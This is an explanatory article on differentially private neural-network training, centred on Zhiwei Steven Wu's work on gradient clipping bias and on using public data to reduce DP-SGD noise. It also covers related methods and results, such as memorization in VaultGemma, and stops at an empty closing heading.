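# Zhiwei Steven Wu's research on differentially private training of neural networks

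## How private training works and why it costs accuracy

Zhiwei Steven Wu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to train neural networks on sensitive data, such as medical images or browsing histories. He works on networks trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. These networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, and three of Wu's papers examine why and how to reduce the gap. He wrote *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) with Xiangyi Chen and Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota. He wrote *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension* (2020), a paper for the 2021 ICLR conference, with Yingxue Zhou of Minnesota and Arindam Banerjee of the University of Illinois. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) was written with Pratiksha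 Thaker, Amrith Setlur and Virginia Smith, also at Carnegie Mellon.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples. The gradient of the loss on a single example is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The batch average takes less computation than the gradient over the whole dataset and is an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that its errors average to zero over random batches.

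After thousands of such steps, the parameters can hold fine details of individual examples. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) cite an attack in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that recovered images from a facial recognition system using only its inputs and outputs, and an attacker with the parameters has more information than that.

### What the guarantee covers

A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

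Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome here is a complete trained model. Suppose S contains every model that would lead an attacker to conclude that Anna's scan was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, with ε = 0.1 the presence of her scan can raise the probability of S by at most about 10 percent. With ε = 1 it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7, and with ε = 2 by up to 7.4, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and Abadi and colleagues prefer to keep it below one divided by the number of examples. The inequality holds even if the attacker has the parameters, understands the training procedure and controls every other record in the dataset.

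Differential privacy protects less than people might expect. If a model learns from thousands of scans that a certain texture indicates a tumour, anyone can apply that lesson to a patient, whether or not the patient's scan was among them. A person who contributed k records gets a weaker guarantee, with kε in place of ε and a larger δ. The guarantee weakens in the same way for information that recurs across records.

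Google trained the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy that protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement that a fact from only one training sequence is essentially absent from the model, while a fact from many sequences can generally be retrieved. Google prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no case in which it reproduced the rest. Diwan, Wang and Alabi then ran a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that each appear at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them word for word, against 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy.

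The two results are compatible because the privacy guarantee weakens when a passage is repeated. For a passage that occurs five times, VaultGemma's ε of 2 becomes 10, so the guarantee allows a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and rules out very little. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, though, so any estimate of how often these passages occurred in it is a guess.

### One step of DP-SGD

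Abadi and colleagues' algorithm, DP-SGD, makes training private by limiting each example's influence during training and adding noise to mask it. It would be simpler to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters, but they rejected this because in general there is no useful bound on how much one example can change those parameters, and enough noise for the worst case would make the model useless.

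1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability L/N, so a batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient with clip(g, c) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and c is the clipping threshold. A gradient longer than c shrinks to length c, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
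5. Move the parameters a short way against this noisy average.

The second step takes extra memory and time because it requires separate gradients, while ordinary training needs only their average over the batch. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists this overhead among the main obstacles to private training of language models.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient because Gaussian noise protects an example only if one knows in advance the most that example can change the sum, which is called the sensitivity. Earlier theory typically assumed a known limit on the length of every gradient, as Chen and colleagues explain. Nobody has such a limit for a deep network, and computing one would mean finding the worst case over all possible examples and parameter values. DP-SGD instead imposes a limit, c, by clipping, so adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most c, and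 replacing one changes it by at most 2c. Clipping has to come before averaging, because if only the average were clipped, a single enormous gradient could still determine the average's direction.

The noise must grow in proportion to the threshold c to hide Anna's scan. The noisy sum follows one bell curve with her scan and another without it, and their centres lie at most c apart. The more the curves overlap, the less an attacker can learn. If c doubles, the centres can lie twice as far apart, so the curves must be twice as wide to overlap as much as before. Raising the threshold so that long gradients are clipped less therefore requires more noise.

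Each training step loses some privacy, and these losses add up over training. A step reveals nothing about examples outside its batch, so small random batches reduce the privacy loss per step. Abadi and colleagues proved that a noise level σ proportional to (L/N)·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε is enough for T steps. For batches of 1 percent of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their tighter proof gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same algorithm and noise.

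Under the post-processing rule, further processing of a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee, provided that the processing does not use the private data again. This holds because, for any function f, the result f(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outcomes that f maps into S, and the inequality already covers that set. The final parameters can therefore be published, or used to answer a million queries, with no further loss of privacy. A noisy gradient can also be altered before it is used for the update, and Zhou and colleagues build on this step.

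### Where the accuracy goes

Suppose a model has two parameters and the clipping threshold c is 1. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping multiplies it by 1/5 and gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and passes unchanged. The first gradient was ten times as long as the second and is now twice as long. Clipping keeps each gradient's direction but changes how much each one counts in the average. This can change the direction of the average, a systematic error called clipping bias.

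The second loss of accuracy comes from the noise. With c = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 100, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of only 0.01 per coordinate. But in a model with 25,000 parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.01 · √25,000 ≈ 1.58, while the average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than 1. With 100,000 parameters, the noise has a length of about 3.16, and the limit on the average gradient is still 1.

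Training can still make progress because the noise along the gradient's own direction is only about 0.01 and, with a mean of zero, partly cancels over many steps. The noise does harm in the thousands of other directions, where a random move tends to raise the loss if the loss curves upward. The total increase grows with the squared length of the noise, and therefore with the number of parameters. Smaller steps reduce this increase, but training then needs more steps, and each one weakens the privacy guarantee.

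For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Zhou and colleagues cite the result that the excess error of DP-SGD grows as √p/(nε), up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. They also cite the finding that no private method can avoid the dependence on p in the worst case. By that formula, a model with four times the parameters needs twice the data to keep the same error at the same ε. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and many have far more parameters than examples, so the formula suggests that larger networks may lose more accuracy but does not reliably predict how much.

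In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise alone. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts, keeping the clipping threshold at 1 and varying only σ. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each pass over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency, but the repetition needed rose steeply with more noise.

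### The present scale of private training

VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, is still the standard example of a language model trained with differential privacy from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in their technical report *VaultGemma* as the largest such model with openly available parameters, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as the standard example. Private fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has been done on larger models. Google's engineers report in *JAX-Privacy* (2026) that they have privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. Private training is also in everyday use. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google's new system for training Android keyboard models gives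 better accuracy at a smaller ε than its predecessor.

VaultGemma's builders say it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, it scores 39.1 percent, compared with 61.0 for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it scores 11.2 percent, compared with 39.8. Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. VaultGemma got 39.5 percent right and Gemma 3 1B got 50.4 percent. GPT-2 XL got 39.1 percent, although its training data predate all the reference articles used to check the claims. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data but has about twice as many parameters, got 50.3 percent, so a difference in data is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

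Even this level required very large batches. Sinha and McKenna advise using a much smaller model and a much larger batch than usual for private training, because the noise in the average shrinks as the batch grows. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, with σ ≈ 0.61. By the calculation in the small example above, the noise vector is then about 0.04c long, even with a billion parameters. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, it would be nearly 20c long.

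A hospital with a few thousand scans cannot form batches of half a million, but it may be able to use public data, which need no privacy protection. Two of Wu's papers use such data to reduce the noise. Zhou and colleagues use a small public sample to estimate the few directions in which the gradients mostly lie, then discard the noise in all the others. Thaker and colleagues start from a network that already has useful features from public images and privately train only a small classifier on top of it, so far fewer parameters receive noise. They test this on private tasks whose data look very different from the public images.

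Chen and colleagues study clipping bias in their paper. A larger batch does not remove this bias, because averaging more clipped gradients only gives a steadier estimate of the same wrong direction.

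## When clipping gradients misleads training, and when it does not

Chen and colleagues demonstrate clipping bias on a problem with one parameter x and three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The loss on a data point a is ½(x − a)², so its gradient is x − a, and the average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, x = 1. The gradients there are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. Clipping with a threshold of c = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3. Training moves x against the average gradient, so x decreases from the optimum until it settles at −2.5. The gradients at that point are 0.5, 0.5 and −11.5, and they cancel once the last is clipped to −1. The average loss there is about 22.1, compared with 16 at the optimum.

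Without clipping, each data point pulls on x in proportion to its distance, so one distant point can balance two nearer ones. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, every point more than 1 away pulls equally hard, so the two points at −3 outweigh the distant one. Raising the threshold reduces the error. For thresholds up to 8, training settles at x = −3 + c/2, so it reaches the optimum only when c reaches 8, where DP-SGD must add eight times as much noise as at c = 1.

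The second example has two data points, −3 and 3, and its optimum is x = 0. The clipped gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere between −2 and 2. They cancel, so every point in this interval is stationary, and training that starts at x = 2 is not pushed toward 0.

### Symmetric noise and the direction of the step

Earlier analyses measured clipping bias by how often clipping changes a gradient, or by how much. They therefore predicted serious damage from small thresholds, yet DP-SGD often works well with them. Chen and colleagues explain this by the shape of the gradient distribution. Write ∇f for the true gradient, the average over all examples, and ξ for the gradient noise, the difference between one example's gradient and ∇f. The noise is symmetric if ξ and −ξ are always equally likely. For symmetric noise, they prove that the expected clipped gradient ḡ satisfies

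- ⟨∇f, ḡ⟩ ≥ ‖∇f‖² · P(‖ξ‖ < c/4) if ‖∇f‖ ≤ ¾c,
- ⟨∇f, ḡ⟩ ≥ ¾c · ‖∇f‖ · P(‖ξ‖ < c/4) if ‖∇f‖ > ¾c.

The inner product ⟨∇f, ḡ⟩ is positive when ḡ is within 90 degrees of ∇f, and a small step against ḡ then lowers the loss.

The proof pairs each noise vector ξ with its opposite. Take c = 1 and ∇f = (0.5, 0). The noise vectors ±(0.1, 0) give gradients of length 0.6 and 0.4, which clipping doesn't change, so their average is exactly ∇f. The noise vectors ±(0, 3) give two long gradients, which clipping shortens by the same factor. Their sideways parts still cancel, and their average is about 0.16 in the direction of ∇f. The noise vectors ±(3, 0) give 3.5 and −2.5 along the first axis, which clipping turns into 1 and −1, so their average is zero. No pair's average points against ∇f after clipping. If one gradient in a pair points partly against ∇f, it is the shorter of the two, and clipping can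 at most make them equally long. Even then, the other gradient contributes at least as much along ∇f as the first does against it.

The second example also has gradients 3.5 and −2.5 at x = 0.5. Its noise is always 3 or −3, which is symmetric, yet training still stalls. This is consistent with the theorem because no noise vector is shorter than c/4, so the factor P(‖ξ‖ < c/4) is zero, which makes the lower bound zero. Symmetry therefore prevents steps in the wrong direction on average but does not guarantee progress.

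For noise that is not symmetric, Chen and colleagues compare its distribution with a symmetric one of their choice. Over a whole run of DP-SGD they prove that

average of P(‖ξ‖ < c/4) · min(‖∇f‖², ¾c‖∇f‖) ≤ A · c · √(p · ln(1/δ))/(nε) + average of W,

where A depends on the loss function and the starting point. The first term on the right is the usual cost of privacy noise. W is a Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of rearranging one distribution into the other. Here the cost of moving a noise vector from a to b is the resulting change in ⟨∇f, clipped gradient⟩. Asymmetry that hardly affects this inner product therefore adds little to the bound. The probability P refers to the symmetric distribution, so the comparison has to be close to the real noise and also contain enough short noise vectors.

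Clipping does no harm with some lopsided gradient distributions. Suppose nine examples out of ten have a gradient of 0 and the tenth has a gradient of 10. Clipping at c = 1 reduces the average from 1 to 0.1 but keeps its direction. Chen and colleagues prove a general version, in which the gradients of well-classified examples scatter symmetrically around zero and the others scatter around a common vector. Clipping is harmful in the first case because many shorter gradients oppose one long gradient.

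They also argue that skewed noise helps if ξ is at least as likely as −ξ whenever ξ points to the same side as ∇f. This condition covers almost no cases beyond symmetric noise, because gradient noise averages to zero by definition. Any extra probability on one side would shift that average, so the two probabilities must be equal.

### Evidence from trained networks

To find out whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with DP-SGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with c = 1 and σ = 1.1. Because a direct test of symmetry is infeasible with so many parameters, they projected the gradients of individual examples onto random planes and plotted the points. Before training, the points were lopsided on both datasets, and they became more symmetric as training went on. At the end of epoch 9 on MNIST,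 the points were roughly symmetric in each of eight random planes.

These plots are weak evidence of symmetry. A distribution is symmetric only if its projection onto every plane is symmetric, and the plots show only eight planes. Random projections also tend to hide irregularities. Each projected coordinate is a weighted sum of thousands of gradient entries, and such sums often look Gaussian, and therefore symmetric, even when the original data are not. Noise from the other directions can hide an asymmetry in a few. The plots are still somewhat informative, because the same method did reveal asymmetry before training.

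In a second measurement, more directly relevant to clipping, Chen and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between each example's gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The histograms were roughly symmetric around 0. Clipping gives all gradients longer than c the same length, so their combined contribution in the direction of the true gradient is proportional to their average cosine. If the cosines were perfectly symmetric around 0, that contribution would be zero. Training needs an average above 0, but nobody can tell by looking at these histograms whether the average is slightly above or slightly below 0.

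A more serious difficulty, reported in the appendix, is that none of the noise vectors among the measured MNIST gradients was shorter than c/4. With the measured distribution, the factor P is therefore zero and the theorem guarantees no progress. Chen and colleagues reply that one can choose a symmetric distribution with more short noise vectors, though this makes W larger. They also found that most gradients were close to zero, with a long tail of large ones. This looks more like the harmless mixture of well-classified and other examples than like a single symmetric distribution, though they say the mixture may not be the full explanation. Other kinds of network may behave differently. Earlier work had found that a threshold of about 10 works best for LSTMs, an older type of language model, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that LSTM gradients are less symmetric.

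### Adding noise before clipping

Chen and colleagues propose handling harmful gradient asymmetry by adding Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s in every coordinate, to each example's gradient before clipping it. This noise is symmetric, and if s is large it dominates the asymmetric gradient noise. They prove that the bias then falls as 1/s². In the first example, s = 10 reduces the average clipped gradient at x = 1 from 0.33 to about 0.015, and training settles near x = 0.8 instead of −2.5. The extra noise gives no privacy guarantee by itself, so DP-SGD must still add its usual noise after clipping.

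The useful signal also shrinks. With one parameter it falls as 1/s, more slowly than the bias, so a large enough s improves the final result but slows training. With p parameters, the extra noise has a length of about s√p and takes up most of the length c allowed after clipping. Chen and colleagues measured ⟨∇f, ḡ⟩ for a true gradient of length 10. Without extra noise the value would be 10. At s = 10 it was 6.8 with one parameter, 0.99 with 100 parameters and 0.1 with 10,000. The privacy noise in each coordinate does not shrink with the signal, so this remedy is a poor fit for neural networks. Chen and colleagues tested it only on their two examples and on an artificial ten-dimensional problem. In these tests, ordinary DP-SGD stopped away from the optimum, and the extra noise let it converge.

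### What clipping can guarantee without symmetry

In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) drop the symmetry assumption and require only that the mean squared length of the gradient noise be at most r². For any threshold c up to 2r, they construct a problem on which every point where clipped SGD can settle has a true gradient of length at least r/12. For larger thresholds, the lower bound is r²/(6c). Their construction resembles the first example, with about 7 percent of the data far from the rest when the threshold is small. Smaller steps and longer training do not remove the error. They also prove that, on every smooth problem, clipped SGD with small enough steps reaches a gradient this small, up to a constant factor, so the worst-case bias is of order min(r, r²/c). In the first example, r is about 5.7, and the true gradient at x = −2.5 has length 3.5.

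This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, who exclude the worst case by assuming near-symmetry. It shows that convergence to the optimum needs some further assumption. When the threshold c exceeds r, doubling c halves the worst-case bias but doubles the privacy noise.

Instead of symmetry, one can assume that every example's gradient lies within a distance R of the true gradient. Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, prove that if the clipping threshold c is above R and the steps shrink suitably, SGD with clipping and added noise converges with probability one. The clipped gradient makes at least 1 − R/c of the progress it would make without gradient noise. In the first example, R is 8, which is also the threshold at which the bias disappears. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic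 Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly proves that with a large enough fixed threshold, the final parameters have the same limiting distribution as without clipping.

These results are hard to use for neural networks. A single outlier can make R very large, as Koloskova and colleagues point out, and nobody knows R in advance. Mukherjee and Liu's proof also allows unlimited training steps at the same noise level, but a fixed ε allows only a limited number at that level.

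Some gradient distributions have such heavy tails that even r is infinite. Earlier proofs of exact convergence for this case rely on a threshold that grows with the number of steps, which would require ever more privacy noise. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) keep the threshold fixed and prove that training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum with high probability. The size of this neighbourhood depends on both the clipping bias and the privacy noise, so their result supports Koloskova and colleagues' conclusion under weaker assumptions.

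### Feeding the clipping error back

Wu and Hong returned to the problem with a method called DiceSGD, which Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023) present in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*. It stores what clipping has removed and returns it in later steps, a technique that engineers call error feedback. With a stored error e that starts at zero, and two thresholds C₁ and C₂, each step does the following:

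1. Compute v = (average of the gradients clipped to C₁) + (e clipped to C₂).
2. Move the parameters a short way against v plus Gaussian noise.
3. Add to e the average of the unclipped gradients, minus v.

In the first example, with both thresholds set to 1, the clipped gradients average 1/3 at the optimum, x = 1. If the stored error e is −1/3, then v = 0 and x does not move. The unclipped gradients average zero, so e also stays at −1/3, and the optimum is now a fixed point. At x = −2.5 the clipped gradients cancel, but the unclipped ones average −3.5. The stored error therefore drops to −3.5 after one step, is clipped to −1 in the next update, and moves x back towards the optimum. In general, the parameters stay constant on average only if v averages zero, and e does so only if the average of v equals the true gradient. Both conditions can hold only where the true gradient is zero. The average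 of the clipped gradients has norm at most C₁, so if C₂ ≥ C₁, the clipped error can be large enough to cancel it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, at ε = 2. With c = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5 percent with DP-SGD and 97.5 percent with DiceSGD, compared with 99.0 percent without privacy. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 78.9, 86.5 and 92.0 percent. Raising c to 1 changed DiceSGD's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On both datasets, DiceSGD recovered more than half of the accuracy that DP-SGD lost, although ImageNet's overlap with the CIFAR classes makes these tasks easier than most private ones.

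The baseline may have been weak. Zhang and colleagues trained for only three epochs and chose among three step sizes. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) list a different clipping method that reached 96.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, also after pretraining on ImageNet. They re-ran 11 recent techniques for private training and found that only seven kept all of their gains on other datasets or models. They also warn that one lucky run can look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues give a single accuracy per setting, without the spread between runs.

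DiceSGD's privacy guarantee covers the parameters only if the stored error e stays secret, because e comes from unclipped private gradients and contains no noise of its own. A hospital could not publish a training checkpoint that includes e. The method also needs more noise than DP-SGD. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as slight, a constant factor, but the constant in their privacy theorem can be large. With C₁ = C₂ = 0.1, batches of 1,000 examples and gradient norms of up to 1, the formula gives a noise standard deviation roughly 13 times what C₁ alone would require.

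The convergence proof assumes that gradients have a maximum length, which is false even for the squared loss in the first example. It also requires C₂ to be at least three times C₁, plus a term that depends on the gradient noise. In the experiments, C₂ = C₁ usually worked best, but the theorem does not cover that setting.

*Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that gradients have a maximum length in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model on their own data. Each client keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and clips only the difference between its latest gradient and this estimate. As the estimate becomes more accurate, the difference becomes shorter than the clipping threshold, and clipping no longer distorts it. The paper shows that an earlier version of this method can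 fail when gradients come from random batches, and fixes this by averaging over time at both the clients and the server. The proof still requires gradient noise with light tails. The method suits a group of hospitals better than a single large dataset, because protecting individual examples this way would require storing a vector as long as the whole model for each one.

In *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026) reduce the bias by changing how they measure a gradient's length. They give less weight to coordinates where gradients are typically large, so clipping shortens those gradients less. They also redistribute the privacy noise across coordinates without changing its total variance. The method estimates typical sizes from earlier noisy gradients, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because of the post-processing rule. It had the highest average accuracy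 on all nine datasets, but the gains over DP-SGD were small. Accuracy rose from 92.62 to 92.82 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, and from 60.91 to 62.21 percent on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 8. Either the method leaves most of the clipping bias in place, or the bias had little effect on accuracy in these tasks.

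## Reducing noise by finding the directions that gradients use

DP-SGD adds noise in all p coordinates of a model, but the gradients may lie mostly in far fewer directions. Zhou and colleagues checked this on a two-layer network with about 130,000 parameters, trained on MNIST. They computed the second moment matrix of the gradients, the average of g·gᵀ over each example's gradient g. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the gradients along that direction. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, both in ordinary training and in DP-SGD with σ = 1 or 2. If k directions hold most of a gradient's length, discarding the components in all other directions removes their noise and loses little of the gradient.

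### Projected DP-SGD

The private gradients would reveal these directions, but reading them off would cost privacy. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a small set of m public examples. Each step of their method, Projected DP-SGD, does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of every public example at the current parameters.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the public gradients' second moment matrix.
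3. Compute the noisy average gradient of a private batch, as in DP-SGD.
4. Project the noisy average onto the k eigenvectors, which keeps the part along them and drops the rest.
5. Move the parameters a short way against the projected gradient.

The privacy guarantee is the same as for DP-SGD with the same σ. The projection depends only on the public examples and the current parameters, which earlier noisy steps produced, so applying it to the already private gradient is post-processing.

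In the earlier example with 25,000 parameters, the noise had a length of about 1.58. With k = 50, its length is 0.01 · √50 ≈ 0.07. The noise along each of the 50 directions is still 0.01, so the reduction comes entirely from removing the noise along the other 24,950.

Clipping a gradient before projecting it loses some of the signal. Suppose a gradient has length 1 inside the subspace and length 2 outside it, so its total length is about 2.24. Clipping at c = 1 shrinks the inside part to 0.45 because of the outside part, which the projection then discards. Projecting first would keep the inside part at length 1 with the same noise. *AdaDPIGU* (2025) describes a 2023 method, PCDPSGD, that projects before clipping.

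### What the error bound requires

For smooth losses, convex or not, Zhou and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors in the first term,

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ A · k/(nε) + B · Λ · ln p/m,

where A and B depend on the loss, and B also on how varied the possible gradients are. The first term is the cost of privacy noise. The second is the cost of misjudging the subspace from only m public examples. Λ is the average of 1/α² over training, where α is the gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue.

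The first term in Zhou and colleagues' bound has k where the earlier rate for DP-SGD, √p/(nε), has √p, although they describe the result as replacing p with k. The first term is therefore an improvement only if k is below √p, which is about 158 for 25,000 parameters. At k = 50, the improvement is about threefold, ignoring constants, whereas p/k is 500.

The square root seems to be missing because the theorem uses a step size of 1/√T for T steps, whatever the value of k. Steps smaller by a factor of √k would slow the optimisation but reduce the effect of the noise, and the two errors would then balance at √k/(nε). With that error rate, the projection would help for any k below p.

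The second term contains neither n nor ε, so using more private data or weakening the privacy guarantee does not reduce the error from a poor subspace.

Bounding this term is difficult because the method uses the same public examples at every step. These examples influence the parameters through earlier projections, so they may be unrepresentative at the parameter values that training reaches. Using a separate group of them at each step would avoid this problem but increase the error in the estimated matrix by a factor of √T. Zhou and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all parameter values that training could reach. The bound grows only logarithmically with p if the gradient's entries, sorted by size, fall at least as fast as 1/√j, where j is an entry's rank. The entries did fall quickly in their MNIST network.

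The bound depends on three further assumptions. First, the public examples must come from the same distribution as the private ones. Second, the eigenvalue gap must persist during training. If it shrinks as t^(−1/4) over the steps t, Λ grows like nε, and m must grow like nε to stop the second term from growing. The gap must also occur at the chosen k. A spectrum with a few dominant eigenvalues has its largest gap right after them, so the gap after the 50th may be small. Third, the part of the gradient outside the subspace must on average be at most a constant times the part inside. The theory also assumes a known limit on gradient length, so it leaves out clipping bias.

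### Results on two image datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each, they used 10,000 private and 100 public images and trained a convolutional network with about 25,000 parameters for 30 epochs in batches of 250. They set k to 50 for MNIST and 70 for Fashion MNIST.

Projected DP-SGD was more accurate than DP-SGD at ε of 0.42 or less on MNIST and 0.72 or less on Fashion MNIST, but less accurate at larger ε, where privacy is weaker. This fits the bound, because the projection discards the same part of the gradient at every ε, while the noise it removes shrinks as ε grows. Projecting onto 50 directions reduces the length of the noise from about 11.4 to 0.5 at ε = 0.23 (σ = 18), and from about 2.5 to 0.1 at ε = 1.09 (σ = 4).

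Random directions mostly failed to improve on DP-SGD, even with k = 800, so the public images supplied useful information. With 25,000 parameters, a random subspace of that size holds on average only 3.2 percent of a gradient's squared length. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) uses random projection to reduce the memory that private training needs.

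On MNIST at ε = 0.23, k = 50 directions worked best among values from 10 to 50, and 100 public images did about as well as 150. Finding eigenvectors at every step is slow, but the subspace could be recomputed every 10 or 20 steps with little loss of accuracy. Storage is a harder limit for large models, since 50 directions for a model of VaultGemma's size would take 50 billion numbers.

These conditions are favourable because the public images came from the same dataset as the private ones and both tasks are easy. On Fashion MNIST, Zhou and colleagues started projecting only at epoch 15 because this worked better, so half of the training was ordinary DP-SGD. The reported ε does not include the privacy loss from trying out such settings.

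### Keeping the rest of the gradient

At the same conference, Yu, Zhang and colleagues presented a similar method, gradient embedding perturbation, in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility* (2021). They also find k directions from public gradients, but split each private gradient into the part along these directions and the residual, the part outside them. They clip the two parts separately, add noise to both and recombine them. The residual still receives noise in all p coordinates, but if it is short, it can have a low clipping threshold and therefore little noise.

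For convex losses, the error of Yu and colleagues' method is of order √k/(nε) + r·√p/(nε), where r is the average squared error of approximating the private gradients within the public subspace. Zhou and colleagues object that this bound still depends on p. They add that the proof needs fresh public examples at every step, and that anyone with so much public data might not need the private data. However, both terms shrink as the private dataset grows. When the subspace approximates the gradients poorly, Yu and colleagues' method adds more noise, while Projected DP-SGD permanently loses part of the gradient. Keeping the residual therefore protects against this loss when the public data come from a different source than the private data, as they usually do.

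### Choosing the public data

Wu returned to this problem with Xin Gu and Gautam Kamath. In *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023) propose a way to rank candidate public datasets before training. They take one batch of private and one batch of public images, give them random labels, and compute every image's gradient in the untrained model. They then find the top k directions of each batch and the angles θ₁, …, θₖ between the two subspaces. The gradient subspace distance is

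d = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ),

which is 0 if the subspaces coincide and grows as they turn apart. Gu and colleagues prove that a larger distance raises the upper bound on the error of Yu and colleagues' method.

They tested the ranking on ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays labelled with 14 lung diseases, at ε = 2. They started from a large network pretrained on ImageNet and used Yu and colleagues' method to privately train only its last layer, which has about 28,000 parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

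| Public data | Distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.15 | 69.02% |
| Chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou | 0.36 | 66.62% |
| None (DP-SGD) | – | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday photographs) | 0.55 | 48.80% |

With CIFAR-100, the model did no better than guessing, a surprisingly large drop in accuracy for a method that keeps the residual. Clipping may explain this. Gu and colleagues clipped the part of each gradient inside the subspace at 3 and the residual at 1, so a gradient mostly outside the subspace would lose much of its length.

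Unrelated public data helped in other tasks. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy was 79.77 percent without public data, 84.54 percent with photographs of flowers and 83.91 percent with MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58.63 percent with public images from CIFAR-100 and 57.64 percent with images from CIFAR-10 itself, and CIFAR-100 had the smaller distance. In all four tasks, a smaller distance went with better results, although some differences were only a fraction of a percentage point.

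A hospital can use the distance to rank public datasets, but not to decide whether to use any of them. MNIST, at a distance of 0.50 from Fashion MNIST, raised accuracy by about 4 points, while CIFAR-100, at 0.55 from the X-rays, lowered AUC by 16 points. Bao and Bindschaedler also call the choice of public data crucial.

The basic distance computation is not private because it uses unprotected gradients from a batch of private images. Gu and colleagues consider this leak minor and compare it to the leak from choosing training settings on private data, which researchers usually ignore. They also give a private version, but their accuracy guarantee for it covers only k = 1 and requires a number of private examples that grows with p. Using a small network can reduce that number, and distances from a network with about 30,000 parameters ranked the public datasets for the X-rays in the same order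 as much larger networks did.

### Whether the longest part of the gradient is the useful part

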